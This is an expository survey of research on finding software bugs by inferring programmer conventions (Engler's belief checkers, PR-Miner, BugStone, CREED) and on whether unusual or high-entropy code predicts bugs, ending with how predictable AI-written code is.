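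The researchers extended this to functions that do the same job in different drivers. Of the functions that Linux drivers supplied for writing to a device, 55 treated their second argument as dangerous and two followed it directly. All these functions receive the same kind of argument, so the tool needed only one that treated it as dangerous, rather than a majority, to expose the two that did not.

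A contradiction does not always mean there is a bug. Kernel programmers often check for a condition that should be impossible, such as a null pointer, and call `panic` to stop the machine if it occurs. The code after that call can safely follow the pointer, but a naive checker would report it. A 16-line addition that recognises such calls removed hundreds of false positives. Most of the other false positives came from macros, pieces of code that the compiler inserts wherever their names appear. A macro may check for null just in case, even if the programmer using it is sure the pointer is not null. The researchers also had to distinguish mistaken repeated checks from sensible caution, so they set a limit of about ten lines between the two checks.

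### Ranking deviations

MAY beliefs need different treatment because a contradiction may only mean that the belief came from a coincidence. Engler and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up program that has one lock and two variables, a and b. The program uses a four times, three of them while holding the lock. It uses b three times, only once while holding the lock. The lock probably protects a, and the single use of b under the lock is probably a coincidence.

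The tool starts by assuming that every lock protects every variable. It checks each use, counts how often the assumption holds, and calculates a score:

```
z = (e/n − p0) / √(p0 · (1 − p0) / n)
```

Here n is the number of checks, e is the number that succeeded, and p0 is the baseline success rate, which the researchers usually set to 0.9. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much a success rate typically varies by chance in n checks. So z is the number of standard errors by which the observed rate exceeds p0.

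| Successes | Calculation | z |
|---|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | (0.999 − 0.9) / 0.0095 | 10.4 |
| 3 of 4 (variable a) | (0.75 − 0.9) / 0.15 | −1.0 |
| 1 of 3 (variable b) | (0.333 − 0.9) / 0.173 | −3.3 |

The score correctly ranks a above b, and it ranks both far below a rule with a thousand examples. A plain percentage would not reflect the amount of evidence. In a talk about the same work, *How to find lots of bugs in real code*, Engler, Chelf and colleagues point out that a rule that succeeds in its only check scores 100%, which beats 999 out of 1,000. The z for the rule with one check is only 0.3.

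At first the researchers used z to choose rules. They treated every belief with a z above some threshold as certain and pooled the resulting error reports. With a low threshold they got too many false positives, and with a high one they found nothing interesting. They got much better results by ranking the error reports themselves by z, reading from the top, and stopping when too many were false.

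The checker described in the talk looked for functions that free memory, which means returning it to the system so that no code should use it afterward. If programmers rarely use a pointer after passing it to some function, they may believe that the function frees it.

| Function and argument | Checks | Errors | z in the talk | z if p0 = 0.9 | Marked as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `kfree`, first | 2,623 | 60 | 48.87 | 13.2 | no |
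| `kfree_skb`, first | 1,070 | 13 | 31.92 | 9.6 | no |
| `page_cache_release`, first | 117 | 3 | 10.3 | 2.7 | yes |
| `dev_kfree_skb`, first | 109 | 4 | 9.67 | 2.2 | no |
| `cmd_free`, second | 18 | 1 | 3.77 | 0.6 | no |
| `drm_free_buffer`, second | 15 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.4 | no |
| `cmd_free`, first | 18 | 2 | 3.2 | −0.2 | yes |

The scores in the talk fit p0 = 0.5, but 0.9 gives the same order. A threshold of 10 would have kept the false rule about `page_cache_release` and thrown out three genuine rules below it. One of those three exposed a serious security hole in a disk driver, which freed the same memory twice after a failed copy. A user could trigger this on purpose. A person reading down the list would have found the hole after dismissing one bad rule.

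For each pair of functions, the researchers also ranked the reports. A function that makes both calls on most of its paths but omits the second on one path is probably wrong, while one that never makes the second call may just be a wrapper that acquires a lock for some other function.

### What the checkers found

The table combines the results that Engler and colleagues report for Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system.

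| Checker | Method | Bugs | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for null, then use | contradiction | 79 | 26 |
| Use, then check for null | contradiction | 102 | 4 |
| Redundant null checks | contradiction | 24 | 10 |
| Dangerous user pointers | contradiction | 30 | 19 |
| Inconsistent use of `IS_ERR` | contradiction | 5 | 6 |
| Results not checked for null | statistics | 195 | 37 |
| Memory used after being freed | statistics | 23 | 11 |
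| Missing second call of a pair | statistics | 23 | 11 |

The user-pointer checker found five more bugs in an older version of Linux, but the researchers don't say how many false positives it produced there. Overall, about one report in five was false for both methods. This rate makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers usually read only the top of each list. But they sent almost all the bugs to the kernel's developers, many of whom fixed them immediately, so the successes don't depend only on the researchers' judgement.

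The `IS_ERR` checker came out of a lucky accident. The Linux function `seg_alloc` signals failure by returning an error number encoded as a pointer, and its callers must test for this with `IS_ERR`. The statistical checker flagged a caller that did so correctly, because it hadn't compared the result with null. The researchers investigated why the checker had inferred that a null comparison was needed, and found another caller that made one. The checker had detected the inconsistency, but a person had to work out which caller was right. If `seg_alloc` failed in the second caller, the kernel would treat the error number as an address and overwrite whatever was stored there. The researchers considered this one of the worst errors among the more than a thousand they had examined by hand.

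### What each method assumes

Checkers that look for contradictions assume only that the author means the code to make sense. They need just two conflicting lines, so they can work on a program unlike any other. They do use some conventions, such as the meaning of `panic`, but mainly to avoid false positives. Their success is therefore weak evidence that bug finding depends on statistical regularity.

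Statistical checkers assume a lot more. They need many examples, and the formula treats each one as an independent coin toss, which copied code is not. Suppose 99 functions follow a rule and one breaks it, giving a z of 3.0. If programmers then paste the faulty function into 19 other places, z falls to −2.5, although nobody has made a new decision about the rule. This could realistically happen, since the researchers found pasted copies of one locking error in five drivers and of one use of freed memory in seven places.

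These tools also depend on most programmers being right. Engler and colleagues accept this, and remark that if programmers were usually wrong, there would be worse problems than a few missed bugs. But common practice can be out of date. In one commercial system, four places checked whether the function `GetFrame` had failed, although it never returned. An early version could fail, and after the function changed, programmers kept copying the old checks from each other.

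The formula is not specific to code, so one could also apply it to a set of trained networks if they provided enough independent examples. Measuring how surprising a line of code is to a language model is a separate way to look for bugs.

### Names and other latent specifications

Programmers leave many hints about their intentions for people who will read their code. Engler and colleagues call these hints latent specifications, and tools can use them too. The simplest are names. A function with "alloc" in its name probably allocates memory, and one with "unlock" probably releases a lock. Others are habits, such as returning a null pointer or a negative number to signal failure, or calling `panic` where execution should never continue.

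The checkers relied heavily on hints from names. The freed-memory checker could in principle test every argument of every function, but this took too much computation, so it looked only at functions with suggestive names. The search for paired functions gave extra weight to names containing words like "lock" or "release". The user-pointer checker needed to know when kernel code had received a pointer from the kernel itself and the pointer was therefore safe to follow. Both Linux and OpenBSD happened to record this in variables with names like `from_user`.

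So even the statistical results depend on names and other conventions meant for human readers, as well as on counting. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) later measured how much names contribute. Its tool identifies functions that hand over or take back a resource, such as memory or an open file. On the Mac OS X kernel, the tool was right 81.2% of the time without using names, and 89.1% of the time when it also considered ten name fragments such as "alloc" and "get". With names and initial guesses but no information about behaviour, it identified such functions 22% to 33% less accurately. So names helped, but most of the information was in how programmers used the functions.

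### Fewer templates and smaller samples

A weakness of the original approach is that someone has to think of each template. *PR-Miner* (Li and Zhou, 2005) removed this step with a technique that shops use to find products that customers often buy together. The tool turns each function into a set of the things it mentions, such as other functions, variables and data types, then searches for combinations that appear in many sets. If nearly every function that contains X also contains Y, then "X requires Y" becomes a rule, and any function with X but not Y may have a bug.

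One rule of this kind concerned SCSI devices, a family that includes many disks. To set one up, a Linux driver has to call one function to allocate a data structure, another to register the device, and a third to scan it. The tool found this combination 27 times, along with two places where the scan was missing, which Li and Zhou reported as bugs. Only 14% of the rules the tool extracted had two elements, so a template for pairs would have missed most of them.

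The tool took less than two minutes to process programs of up to three million lines. Of its 60 top-ranked reports for Linux, the database PostgreSQL and the web server Apache, 23 were confirmed bugs. Like Engler and colleagues, Li and Zhou assume that the software works correctly most of the time.

The approach can work with a modest number of examples. *Mining Patterns and Violations using Concept Analysis* describes a case from the Ruby interpreter. Seventeen functions called both `va_start` and `va_end`, which C programs use to start and finish reading a variable-length list of arguments. One function called only `va_start`, a bug that the developers later fixed.

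But many functions don't have even that many uses. Kremenek and colleagues examined five programs and found that a little over half of the functions they tracked had at most two calls that their tool could use. Only 20% to 30% had five or more. Counting won't work for most of these functions, however repetitive the program is.

Their solution was to combine several weak sources of evidence. Take a program that opens a file, reads from it and closes it:

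```
fp = fopen("myfile.txt");
fread(buffer, fp);
fclose(fp);
```

Suppose a tool has no information about `fopen`, `fread` and `fclose`, which the code calls in that order. If `fopen` returns a resource, a later call must release it, and nothing may use it after that. Only `fclose` can be the call that releases it, because if `fread` did, `fclose` would use the file after its release. The code is also correct if no resource is involved. These are two of the eight ways to assign roles to the three functions, and the other six imply that the code has a bug.

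The tool multiplies a score for each piece of evidence. In the researchers' example, code without a bug scores 0.9 and code with one scores 0.1. A function like `fopen` gets 0.8 for handing over a resource and 0.2 for not doing so, and functions like `fread` and `fclose` get 0.3 for releasing one and 0.7 for not doing so. These numbers are rough guesses. For the correct interpretation, the product is

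```
0.9 · 0.8 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.151
```

Dividing by the sum over all eight possibilities gives a probability of 48%. The version with no resource gets 28%. A single fragment is not very informative, but evidence accumulates across the program. If other code opens files with a different function, `fdopen`, and also closes them with `fclose`, what the tool learns about `fclose` helps it interpret `fdopen`. It can therefore reach a conclusion about a function that is called only once.

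The tool was right about 80% to 90% of the time on four of the five programs. It did worse on Linux, where identifying 70% of the functions that hand over a resource meant mislabelling 30% of those that don't. One cause was Linux's practice of encoding error numbers as pointers, which had also caused problems for the earlier checker. The tool calculated a 99% probability that the function for detecting these numbers didn't fit its model of resources, and the researchers then added a special case for it.

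These results are better evidence than raw counts that the tool works because code is regular. It started without a list of known functions and relied on programmers handling resources in much the same way everywhere. It did worse where Linux programmers had their own convention.

### Commercial experience

Three of Engler's co-authors on the 2001 paper went on to work at Coverity, which turned their research tool into a product in 2002. By the end of 2009, it had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code among them. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, the people who built the tool describe it as an empirical law that a reasonable tool will always find bugs in a large system that nobody has checked before. They reason that programmers who must obey a rule hundreds of times will break it sooner or later.

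The product did not try to find every bug. It handled the easy cases first and skipped constructs that caused too many false positives or were too hard to analyse, sometimes leaving out entire files. This approach suits code that is mostly ordinary, but it can give good results on many programs and still do badly on the unusual parts of each one.

Strange code became a bigger problem as the company grew. In the laboratory, a few people had checked a few programs and adjusted the tool to them. Once there were hundreds of customers, almost every customer's code had some oddity that the developers had not expected, and a tool tuned to the usual case handled these oddities badly. Some of the worst came from compilers that accepted non-standard versions of C, which many customers used. A single unusual line in a file that all the others included could stop the tool from reading any of the code.

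This fits the prediction that an analyser should do worse when the kind of program changes, though the evidence is anecdotal. The product also checked many fixed rules that its developers already knew, so its commercial success doesn't show how well inferred rules work. A comparison by Kremenek and colleagues suggests that inference added something useful. When run on SDL, a graphics and games library, their tool identified more than 40 functions that allocate or release resources and that Coverity's product had missed. Most belonged to obscure outside libraries that nobody had thought to put on the product's list.

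### Rules from past bug fixes

Language models have made it possible to learn a rule from a single example. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes BugStone, which starts from a past bug fix. A language model reads the fix and writes a one-sentence rule. An ordinary program then finds every occurrence of the same function, and the language model judges whether each one breaks the rule.

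In one case, a developer had fixed a driver that failed to check whether `create_singlethread_workqueue` had returned null. BugStone found 197 uses of the same function in Linux and flagged 10 of them. Four of the 10 broke the rule, and three of those four were bugs like the original.

The researchers then applied 135 rules to the whole kernel. Of these, 111 require a program either to check a function's result or to undo some action if an error occurs later, so they closely resemble the templates from 2001. BugStone examined 148,664 pieces of code and flagged 22,568. The researchers checked a random sample of 400 by hand and confirmed 246, or 62%, as real violations. If the sample is representative, the full list contains about 14,000 real violations.

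This success rate is lower than that of the 2001 checkers, but the comparison is unfair because the earlier researchers read only the most promising reports. A real violation is not always a bug. One function did not release memory after a failure, but the functions that called it did. Some startup code omits error handling on purpose, since failures at that stage are unlikely and the module would exit anyway.

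BugStone relies on the same mistake recurring, and it doesn't need most uses to be correct. Wu and colleagues mention a power-management function in Linux that increases a counter even when it fails, which programmers don't expect. It has led to more than ninety bugs in only a few hundred uses. If 90 out of 300 uses were wrong, the rule would get a z of about −11.5, and a statistical checker would rank it near the bottom of its list. BugStone can use one past fix to look for all of these bugs.

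The models did much better when given the rule. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave six models pairs of functions, one with a bug and one with the bug fixed, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Guessing would score 25%. Four of the six models scored below that without a rule, and the best got 37%, but they scored between 53% and 83% when given one. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models seem to need less help.

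### Judging code by a model's knowledge of normal practice

Liu and Böhme (October 2026) returned to the idea of beliefs in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, but dropped the templates and the counting. Their system, CREED, gives a language model one function at a time. The model lists what the function does and what its developer seems to have assumed. It then judges whether each assumption is reasonable by the standards of normal security practice, and works out under what conditions the assumption would fail.

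One of their examples is a function that signs users in to a website and returns the same error message whether the username doesn't exist or the password is wrong. The developer presumably believed that this standard practice would stop attackers from finding out who has an account. But the function runs a slow calculation on the password only if the username exists, so an attacker can tell the two cases apart by timing the response. This resembles the contradictions that Engler and colleagues looked for, except that no fixed template could describe it. A model can find it only by using knowledge of what signing in is for and how people attack it.

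In another example, a function cancels a payment after checking only that the request comes from the right site. Here the assumption itself is unreasonable, since belonging to a site doesn't give someone the right to cancel other people's payments.

Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 functions with security flaws that became public between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of its underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 flaws and produced 310 reports, or 7.9 per explained flaw. The same model with more general instructions and extra time to reason explained 34 flaws and produced 11.3 reports per explained flaw.

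Many of the extra reports were not false alarms. The researchers read the first report for each function, and 37 of the 50 described a real flaw, though 14 of those described a different flaw from the one they were looking for. Most of the mistakes arose because the model was given only one function, and code elsewhere already prevented the problem. But every function in the test was known to have a flaw, so the results don't show how many false alarms CREED would raise on ordinary code. When the researchers gave it the corrected versions, it still reported the original flaw in six cases.

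The researchers judged that 21 of the 50 flaws could not be written as a general pattern for a conventional analyser, even an ideal one. CREED explained 15 of these. It did less well when a rule was specific to one application. In one program, for instance, users who weren't allowed to download a file weren't supposed to share it either. The model could not have inferred this from the function or from general security practice. Counting might have helped if other parts of the program enforced the rule.

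Unlike the statistical checkers, CREED doesn't need the program it examines to repeat anything. It still depends on common practice, because a language model learns what is normal from a large amount of code and text, most of it written by people. The training data in effect supplies the repetition that Engler and colleagues looked for inside Linux. Liu and Böhme did not test how much CREED depends on this. It may well struggle with code whose purpose and conventions are unlike anything people have written about.

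## Tests of whether unusual code is buggy code

Statistical checkers look for code that breaks a particular rule. A simpler approach is to run a language model over a program and flag every line with high cross-entropy, whether or not it breaks a rule. If this worked well, it would strongly support the idea that bug finding depends on naturalness, because the tool would use almost no other information.

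### How a line gets its score

Baishakhi Ray, Vincent Hellendoorn and colleagues tested whether unusual code is buggy in *On the “naturalness” of buggy code*. For each file, they trained a cache model on all the other files in the project and took the local patterns from the file itself. The model predicted every token from the tokens before it and from those after it. They call a line's cross-entropy its entropy.

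These raw scores are hard to compare, because some kinds of line are always more surprising than others. A line that declares a new function usually contains a new name, so it scores high even if nothing is wrong with it. The first line of a `for` loop is usually repetitive and scores low, yet loops contain more bugs than, say, the lines that import libraries. The researchers therefore compared each line with others of its own grammatical type:

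```
z = (entropy of the line − average entropy for its type) / standard deviation for its type
```

Suppose function declarations average 7.5 bits with a standard deviation of 2, and loop headers average 3 bits with a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures). A declaration at 8 bits has a z of 0.25, while a loop header at 5 bits has a z of 2. The loop header therefore ranks as more suspicious, although its raw score is lower. In their final version, the researchers also multiplied z by a weight for how often lines of that type had been buggy in the past. Because this weight comes from the project's bug history, the final score doesn't measure naturalness alone.

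Scores from large language models have a similar problem. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) recommends measuring surprise over meaningful units of code instead of giving a whole snippet one score. It also warns that perplexities from different models are hard to compare, because models split the same code into different tokens.

### Buggy lines in ten Java projects

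Ray and colleagues studied ten Java projects, each during the year when its developers fixed the most bugs. They found 7,139 bug fixes by searching for words like "error" and "fix" in commit messages. If a fix deleted or changed a line, they counted that line as buggy and traced it back through monthly copies of the project.

Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits and other lines 5.34. The difference is statistically very clear but small compared with the variation among lines. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.26. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen buggy line would score higher than a randomly chosen other line about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

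The table shows how the result depends on the size of the fix. Each row includes the smaller fixes from the rows above it.

| Lines deleted by the fix | Share of all fixes | Buggy lines above other lines, in bits | Cohen's d | Drop after the fix, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.95–2.00 | 0.61 | 1.58–1.67 |
| up to 7 | 44% | 1.15–1.17 | 0.36 | 0.98–1.04 |
| up to 50 | 72% | 0.58–0.59 | 0.18 | 0.39–0.44 |
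| up to 100 | 81% | 0.55–0.57 | 0.17 | 0.36–0.41 |
| any number | 100% | 0.86–0.87 | 0.26 | 0.69–0.74 |

The last column compares the buggy lines with the lines that replaced them. In the search library Lucene, for example, a programmer called `directory.mkdir()` to create a folder without checking whether it succeeded. That line scored 9.21 bits, while the corrected code, which followed the usual pattern of checking the result, scored 5.34.

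In other cases, the scores were misleading. In the networking library Netty, a programmer copied an error message from elsewhere and forgot to replace `maxChunkSize` with `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line scored only 2.70 bits because it repeated existing text, while the corrected line scored 8.45. In another project, a harmless line that set up a logger scored 9.89 only because nobody had used that logger before.

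Surprising bugs also tended to be short-lived. Bugs that developers fixed within nine months had clearly higher entropy than longer-lived ones, and their entropy dropped by about 2.7 bits after the fix. The drop was at most 0.18 bits for bugs that lasted between nine months and two years, and the entropy of the oldest bugs may not have dropped at all. Entropy may therefore be least useful for the bugs that people have the most trouble finding.

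A later study only partly supports this worry. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared about 7,000 bugs that remained after a program's release with an equal number that testing had caught. If testers mostly caught the surprising bugs, the remaining ones should have had lower entropy, but entropy did not significantly separate the two groups, and the age of the code separated them much better.

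### The cost of inspection

A ranking of suspicious lines is useful if it lets people find more bugs while reading less code. Ray and colleagues measured this with a curve that shows what share of the bugs a reviewer has found after reading a given share of the lines, starting with the most suspicious. The score is the area under the curve up to some limit, such as 5% of the code. A reviewer who reads lines at random finds about 5% of the buggy lines in 5% of the code, so the curve is a straight diagonal and the area is

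```
0.5 · 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.00125
```

A method that finds them at twice that rate throughout would get 0.0025. The researchers gave credit in two ways. Full credit counts a bug as found once the reviewer has read any one of its lines, and partial credit counts only the share of its lines that the reviewer has read.

In several projects, the raw entropy scores were no better than random at the 5% limit. With the adjustment for line type and the weights from bug history, the area for small fixes was 93% larger than random with partial credit and 65% larger with full credit. When the researchers included fixes of every size, the advantage was 77% with partial credit but disappeared with full credit, because large fixes touch so many lines that someone reading lines at random will soon come across one of them.

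They then compared entropy with PMD and FindBugs, two popular tools that search Java programs for known patterns of mistakes. On bugs found after release in five projects, entropy did about as well as either tool. The best results came from keeping the tools' priority levels and using entropy to order the warnings within each level.

This is a respectable result for a method that has no list of known mistakes, but PMD in particular was a fairly weak baseline. It produced between 140,000 and 192,000 warnings on versions of the database Derby that had 420,000 to 630,000 lines, about one warning for every three lines. The test also gave the tools credit for marking a buggy line even if the warning had nothing to do with the bug. A correct warning from PMD or FindBugs also describes what might be wrong, whereas a high entropy score only marks the line as unusual.

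### Bug fixes without unrelated changes

Programmers often make unrelated changes in the same commit as a bug fix, such as renaming a variable, deleting old code or tidying up a nearby function. Ray and colleagues cited an estimate that this causes researchers to wrongly associate about 17% of source files with bugs. They argued that the unrelated changes made their effect look smaller than it was, because the lines involved would be ordinary ones. The stronger results for small fixes seemed to support this.

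Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness*, checked this with bug collections from which people had removed unrelated changes. One such collection, *growingBugs*, has 1,911 bugs from Java projects. For each bug, it provides the faulty and fixed versions, a patch containing only the fix, and at least one test that triggers the bug. The 2025 study covers several programming languages and extends a smaller 2022 study, which used two collections and had the same main results.

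Buggy lines were again often less natural than other lines. But the fixed lines were, on average, as unnatural as the buggy ones they replaced. If the bugs had made the lines unnatural, fixing the bugs should have made the lines more natural.

Changes unrelated to the bug could have produced the drop in the 2016 study. Suppose a programmer corrects two faulty lines and also replaces eight lines of clumsy code with a more conventional version. The two corrected lines stay at 6.2 bits, and the other eight go from 6.2 to 5.3 (again, invented figures). The average over all ten lines falls by 0.72 bits, about as much as in the study, even though correcting the faulty lines did not lower it.

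There is some sign of this in the 2016 figures. Both the gap and the drop are larger when fixes of all sizes are counted than when only fixes of up to 100 lines are, so the effect must be larger than average in fixes of more than 100 lines, which are also the most likely to include a lot of tidying up.

But this doesn't easily explain why one-line fixes had the largest drop, since they leave little room for unrelated changes. Some of them may not have been bug fixes in the usual sense. When the researchers checked 300 commits by hand, they confirmed only that the developers had described their changes as fixes. The two studies may also have involved different kinds of bugs.

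Jiang and colleagues also added bugs to working code automatically, using standard small changes such as changing `<` to `<=`. This didn't significantly reduce the naturalness of the lines either. The result is good evidence about whether bugs make code less natural, because nothing else in the code changed. Artificial bugs may differ from the mistakes people make, but here both kinds had hardly any effect on naturalness.

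Buggy code tends to be unusual, but the bugs are probably not what makes it unusual. A plausible common cause is that the programmer is doing something new or complicated, which leads to both unusual lines and more mistakes. Correcting a mistake leaves the line just as new and complicated.

Bugs related to "checking" were an exception, because fixing them made the code significantly more natural. The missing check on `mkdir` seems to be a bug of this kind. Programmers usually check the result of such a call, so the faulty version departs from a common pattern and the fix restores it.

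### How many flagged lines are buggy

Even a real difference between buggy and correct lines can be almost useless for finding bugs if bugs are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 lines, of which 100 are buggy. Suppose also that the scores of buggy and correct lines follow bell curves of equal width, and that buggy lines score 0.26 standard deviations higher on average, as in the 2016 study.

A tool flags every line whose score is above a threshold that 5% of correct lines exceed. This threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average for correct lines, but only 1.645 − 0.26 = 1.385 above the average for buggy ones, and 8.3% of buggy lines exceed it. The tool therefore flags

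```
buggy lines:    100 · 0.083  =   8.3
correct lines:  9,900 · 0.05 = 495
share buggy:    8.3 / (8.3 + 495) = 1.6%
```

A reviewer would have to read about 60 flagged lines to find one that is buggy, compared with 100 lines chosen at random. The tool would also miss 92 of the 100 buggy lines. Using the larger gap for one-line fixes, or a stricter threshold, helps only a little:

| Gap between buggy and correct lines | Correct lines flagged | Buggy lines flagged | Share of flagged lines that are buggy |
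|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 5% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.26 | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.61 | 5% | 15.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.61 | 1% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

If only 1 line in 1,000 is buggy, the share in the first row falls below 0.2%. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues tested real bugs, fewer than 1% of the lines they flagged by naturalness alone were buggy.

### Whether larger models help

N-gram models of code are crude, so researchers have also tested whether low probability under a modern language model is a better sign of bugs. In an early test, *CodeBERT-nt* (2022) used a neural network trained on a large amount of code, and ranked buggy lines about as well as n-gram models did.

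Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, tested three larger models on 395 known bugs in Java programs. They hid each line in turn and measured how surprising it was given the code before and after it. With InCoder (6.7 billion parameters, or weights), the faulty line was among the five most surprising for 116 of the bugs. The number was 55 with StarCoder (15.5 billion) and 41 with a Code Llama model (7 billion). The researchers suggest that InCoder did best because it was trained mainly to fill in missing code, so the type of training seems to have mattered more than size.

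One study concluded that entropy alone is "only somewhat useful" for finding faulty lines. It worked better combined with a standard technique that ranks lines by how often they run in failing tests. That technique alone put the faulty line first for 24 bugs, and reordering its top six lines by InCoder's entropy raised this to 55. The combination needs a failing test, so it helps only after someone has noticed the bug.

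In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) gave models an easier task. For 16,899 pairs of buggy and fixed Java statements, they checked which version each model assigned a higher probability. They also estimated whether each version was in the training data. The table gives the range across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

| Version in the training data | Pairs in which the fix had lower perplexity | Pairs in which the fix had the more probable "weakest" token |
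|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56–58% | 76–79% |
| Both | 49–53% | 73–77% |
| Only the fix | 53–62% | 68–72% |
| Only the bug | 44–58% | 77–79% |

Perplexity, which averages over the whole statement, was barely better than chance. When only the bug was in the training data, two of the three models assigned the bug a higher probability. The drop after one-line fixes in the 2016 study corresponds to about a 66% chance that a randomly chosen buggy line is more surprising than a randomly chosen fixed one. The two studies used different bugs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that average surprise has become more informative.

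Scoring each statement by only its least probable token (last column) worked much better. It worked well even when the model had seen only the buggy version, so familiarity can't be the reason. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) offers an explanation: a program's correctness often depends on a few critical tokens, which an average hides among many easy ones. However, picking the better of two versions is much easier than finding one bad line among thousands. Using the larger, 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model made little difference.

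Focusing on the most uncertain tokens doesn't always help. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured a language model's uncertainty as it wrote programs. Correct and incorrect programs overlapped substantially, both in average entropy and in the entropy of the most uncertain 10% of tokens. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) did somewhat better by training small classifiers to locate faulty lines. Given a random faulty line and a random correct line, the best classifiers scored the faulty one higher 70% to 74% of the time. But the test used only programs already known to be wrong.

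Common mistakes would also remain predictable to a better model. Yang, Kolak and colleagues point out that training rewards a language model for imitating existing code, so even a perfect one might score a subtle error spread over several readable lines as less surprising than a correct but obscure one-line solution.

Language models are much better at finding bugs when people use them in other ways. Rozanov (2026), in *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification*, trained one to mark buggy lines. It did about as well as systems that reason about a file for minutes, but produced only one token per file. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) instead asked models which lines were faulty. On short programs with one buggy line, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the line in 77% of cases when it had ten attempts. Results were much worse on real projects, and close to zero for files with four or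 more buggy lines, though models have improved a lot since then.

Models have become better at finding bugs, but the evidence doesn't show that raw surprise has become a better indicator of them. These studies measured probabilities only from fairly small models, and the strongest current models might behave differently.

### Unusual lines and broken rules

The checkers that Engler and colleagues built in 2001 were right in about four out of five reports, at least near the top of their lists. For a flag to be that reliable when 1 line in 100 is buggy, it must be about 400 times as likely to appear on a buggy line as on a correct one. In the first row of the base-rate table, an entropy flag is only 1.7 times as likely to appear on a buggy line. The comparison is a little unfair, since a checker examines only places where its rule applies, and errors may be more common there than in the program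 as a whole. But that restriction is also much of the reason rules work better.

A line can be surprising because it contains a new name, uses a rare library, does an unusual job or breaks a rule. An entropy score combines all four, and only the last is a good reason to suspect a bug. A tool that looks for unchecked results would ignore the unfamiliar logger and compare the call to `mkdir` only with other calls to `mkdir`. Its report would also name the rule, so a programmer could decide whether it applies.

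Entropy can also miss a broken rule if each line looks normal by itself. *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a few common lines that together follow a pointer after finding that it is null, the same kind of contradiction that Engler and colleagues looked for in Linux. The study traced which lines depend on each other, either because one uses a value that another sets or because one decides whether another runs, and scored each chain of dependent lines as a unit. On three collections of bugs, this put 14% to 40% more buggy lines in the most suspicious fifth of the code than scoring lines separately did.

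Naturalness therefore helps find bugs mainly when a tool can compare code with other code that does the same job. Unusualness in general is a weak sign of error, and much unusual code is probably just new or difficult. An auditor who could measure only how unusual each part of a neural network is would have the same problem with false positives, and would need some equivalent of a rule to separate harmful parts from rare but harmless ones.

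## Code that was not written by people for people

If program analysis works because programmers write conventional code for human readers, it should work less well on code that people didn't write, such as AI-written programs, and on code that lacks the parts meant for readers. Compilation removes most names and all comments, and obfuscation deliberately makes code hard to follow.

### How predictable AI-written code is

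AI writes much of the code at some companies. Anthropic, for example, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares AI-written code with 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, collected from about 34,000 GitHub projects. Three AI models wrote their own version of each function from its description. Two, DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion), covered all three languages. The third was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B for C. All of these models are well behind current ones, and GPT-3.5 is more than three years old.

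For each author and language, the researchers trained n-gram models on 90% of the code and tested them on the rest. AI code was not consistently more predictable than human code. DeepSeek's code was the most predictable in every language, with a cross-entropy of 4.31 bits per token in Python, for example, compared with 5.06 for human code. But GPT-3.5's Python was less predictable than human Python, at 5.26 bits, and Qwen's C was about as predictable as human C (4.59 and 4.61 bits).

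Names explained these mixed results. The researchers replaced every name and every literal value, such as a number, with a label for its role, so that `total = price * 3` would become something like `VARIABLE = VARIABLE * NUMBER`. Human code was then the least predictable in all three languages. In Python it had about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek. These differences are consistent but small, with a perplexity of 1.9 for human code and 1.7 to 1.8 for AI code.

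The comparison also makes human code look more varied than it should. It sets the output of each AI model against code from thousands of people, and Hindle and colleagues had already found that every project has its own patterns. The human functions were also about twice as long. Improta and colleagues think the models left out things like the handling of errors and unusual cases, so some of the difference may come from what the functions do rather than how they are written.

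Another test measured how well a model trained on one author's code predicts another author's. If H(A→B) is the cross-entropy of B's code under a model trained on A's, the distance between the two authors is

```
d(A, B) = ½ · [ (H(A→B) − H(A→A)) + (H(B→A) − H(B→B)) ]
```

Each bracket is the number of extra bits per token a model needs for another author's code, compared with code by the author it was trained on. For example, a model trained on GPT-3.5's Python needed about 6.5 bits per token for human Python and 5.26 for GPT-3.5's own, a difference of 1.2 bits. When the researchers grouped authors by this distance, the first split in every language was between humans and the three AI models. Models from different companies therefore write code more like each other's than like people's, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same public code.

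Models trained on AI code were bad at predicting human code, but models trained on human code were much better at predicting AI code. The AI-trained models had less training text, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that AI code mostly uses a subset of the forms that people use. If so, AI code should contain few forms that are new to an analyser that works well on human code.

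These results show that code can be natural without a human author. The models learned to write code by imitating people, so the results don't show that code can be natural without human influence.

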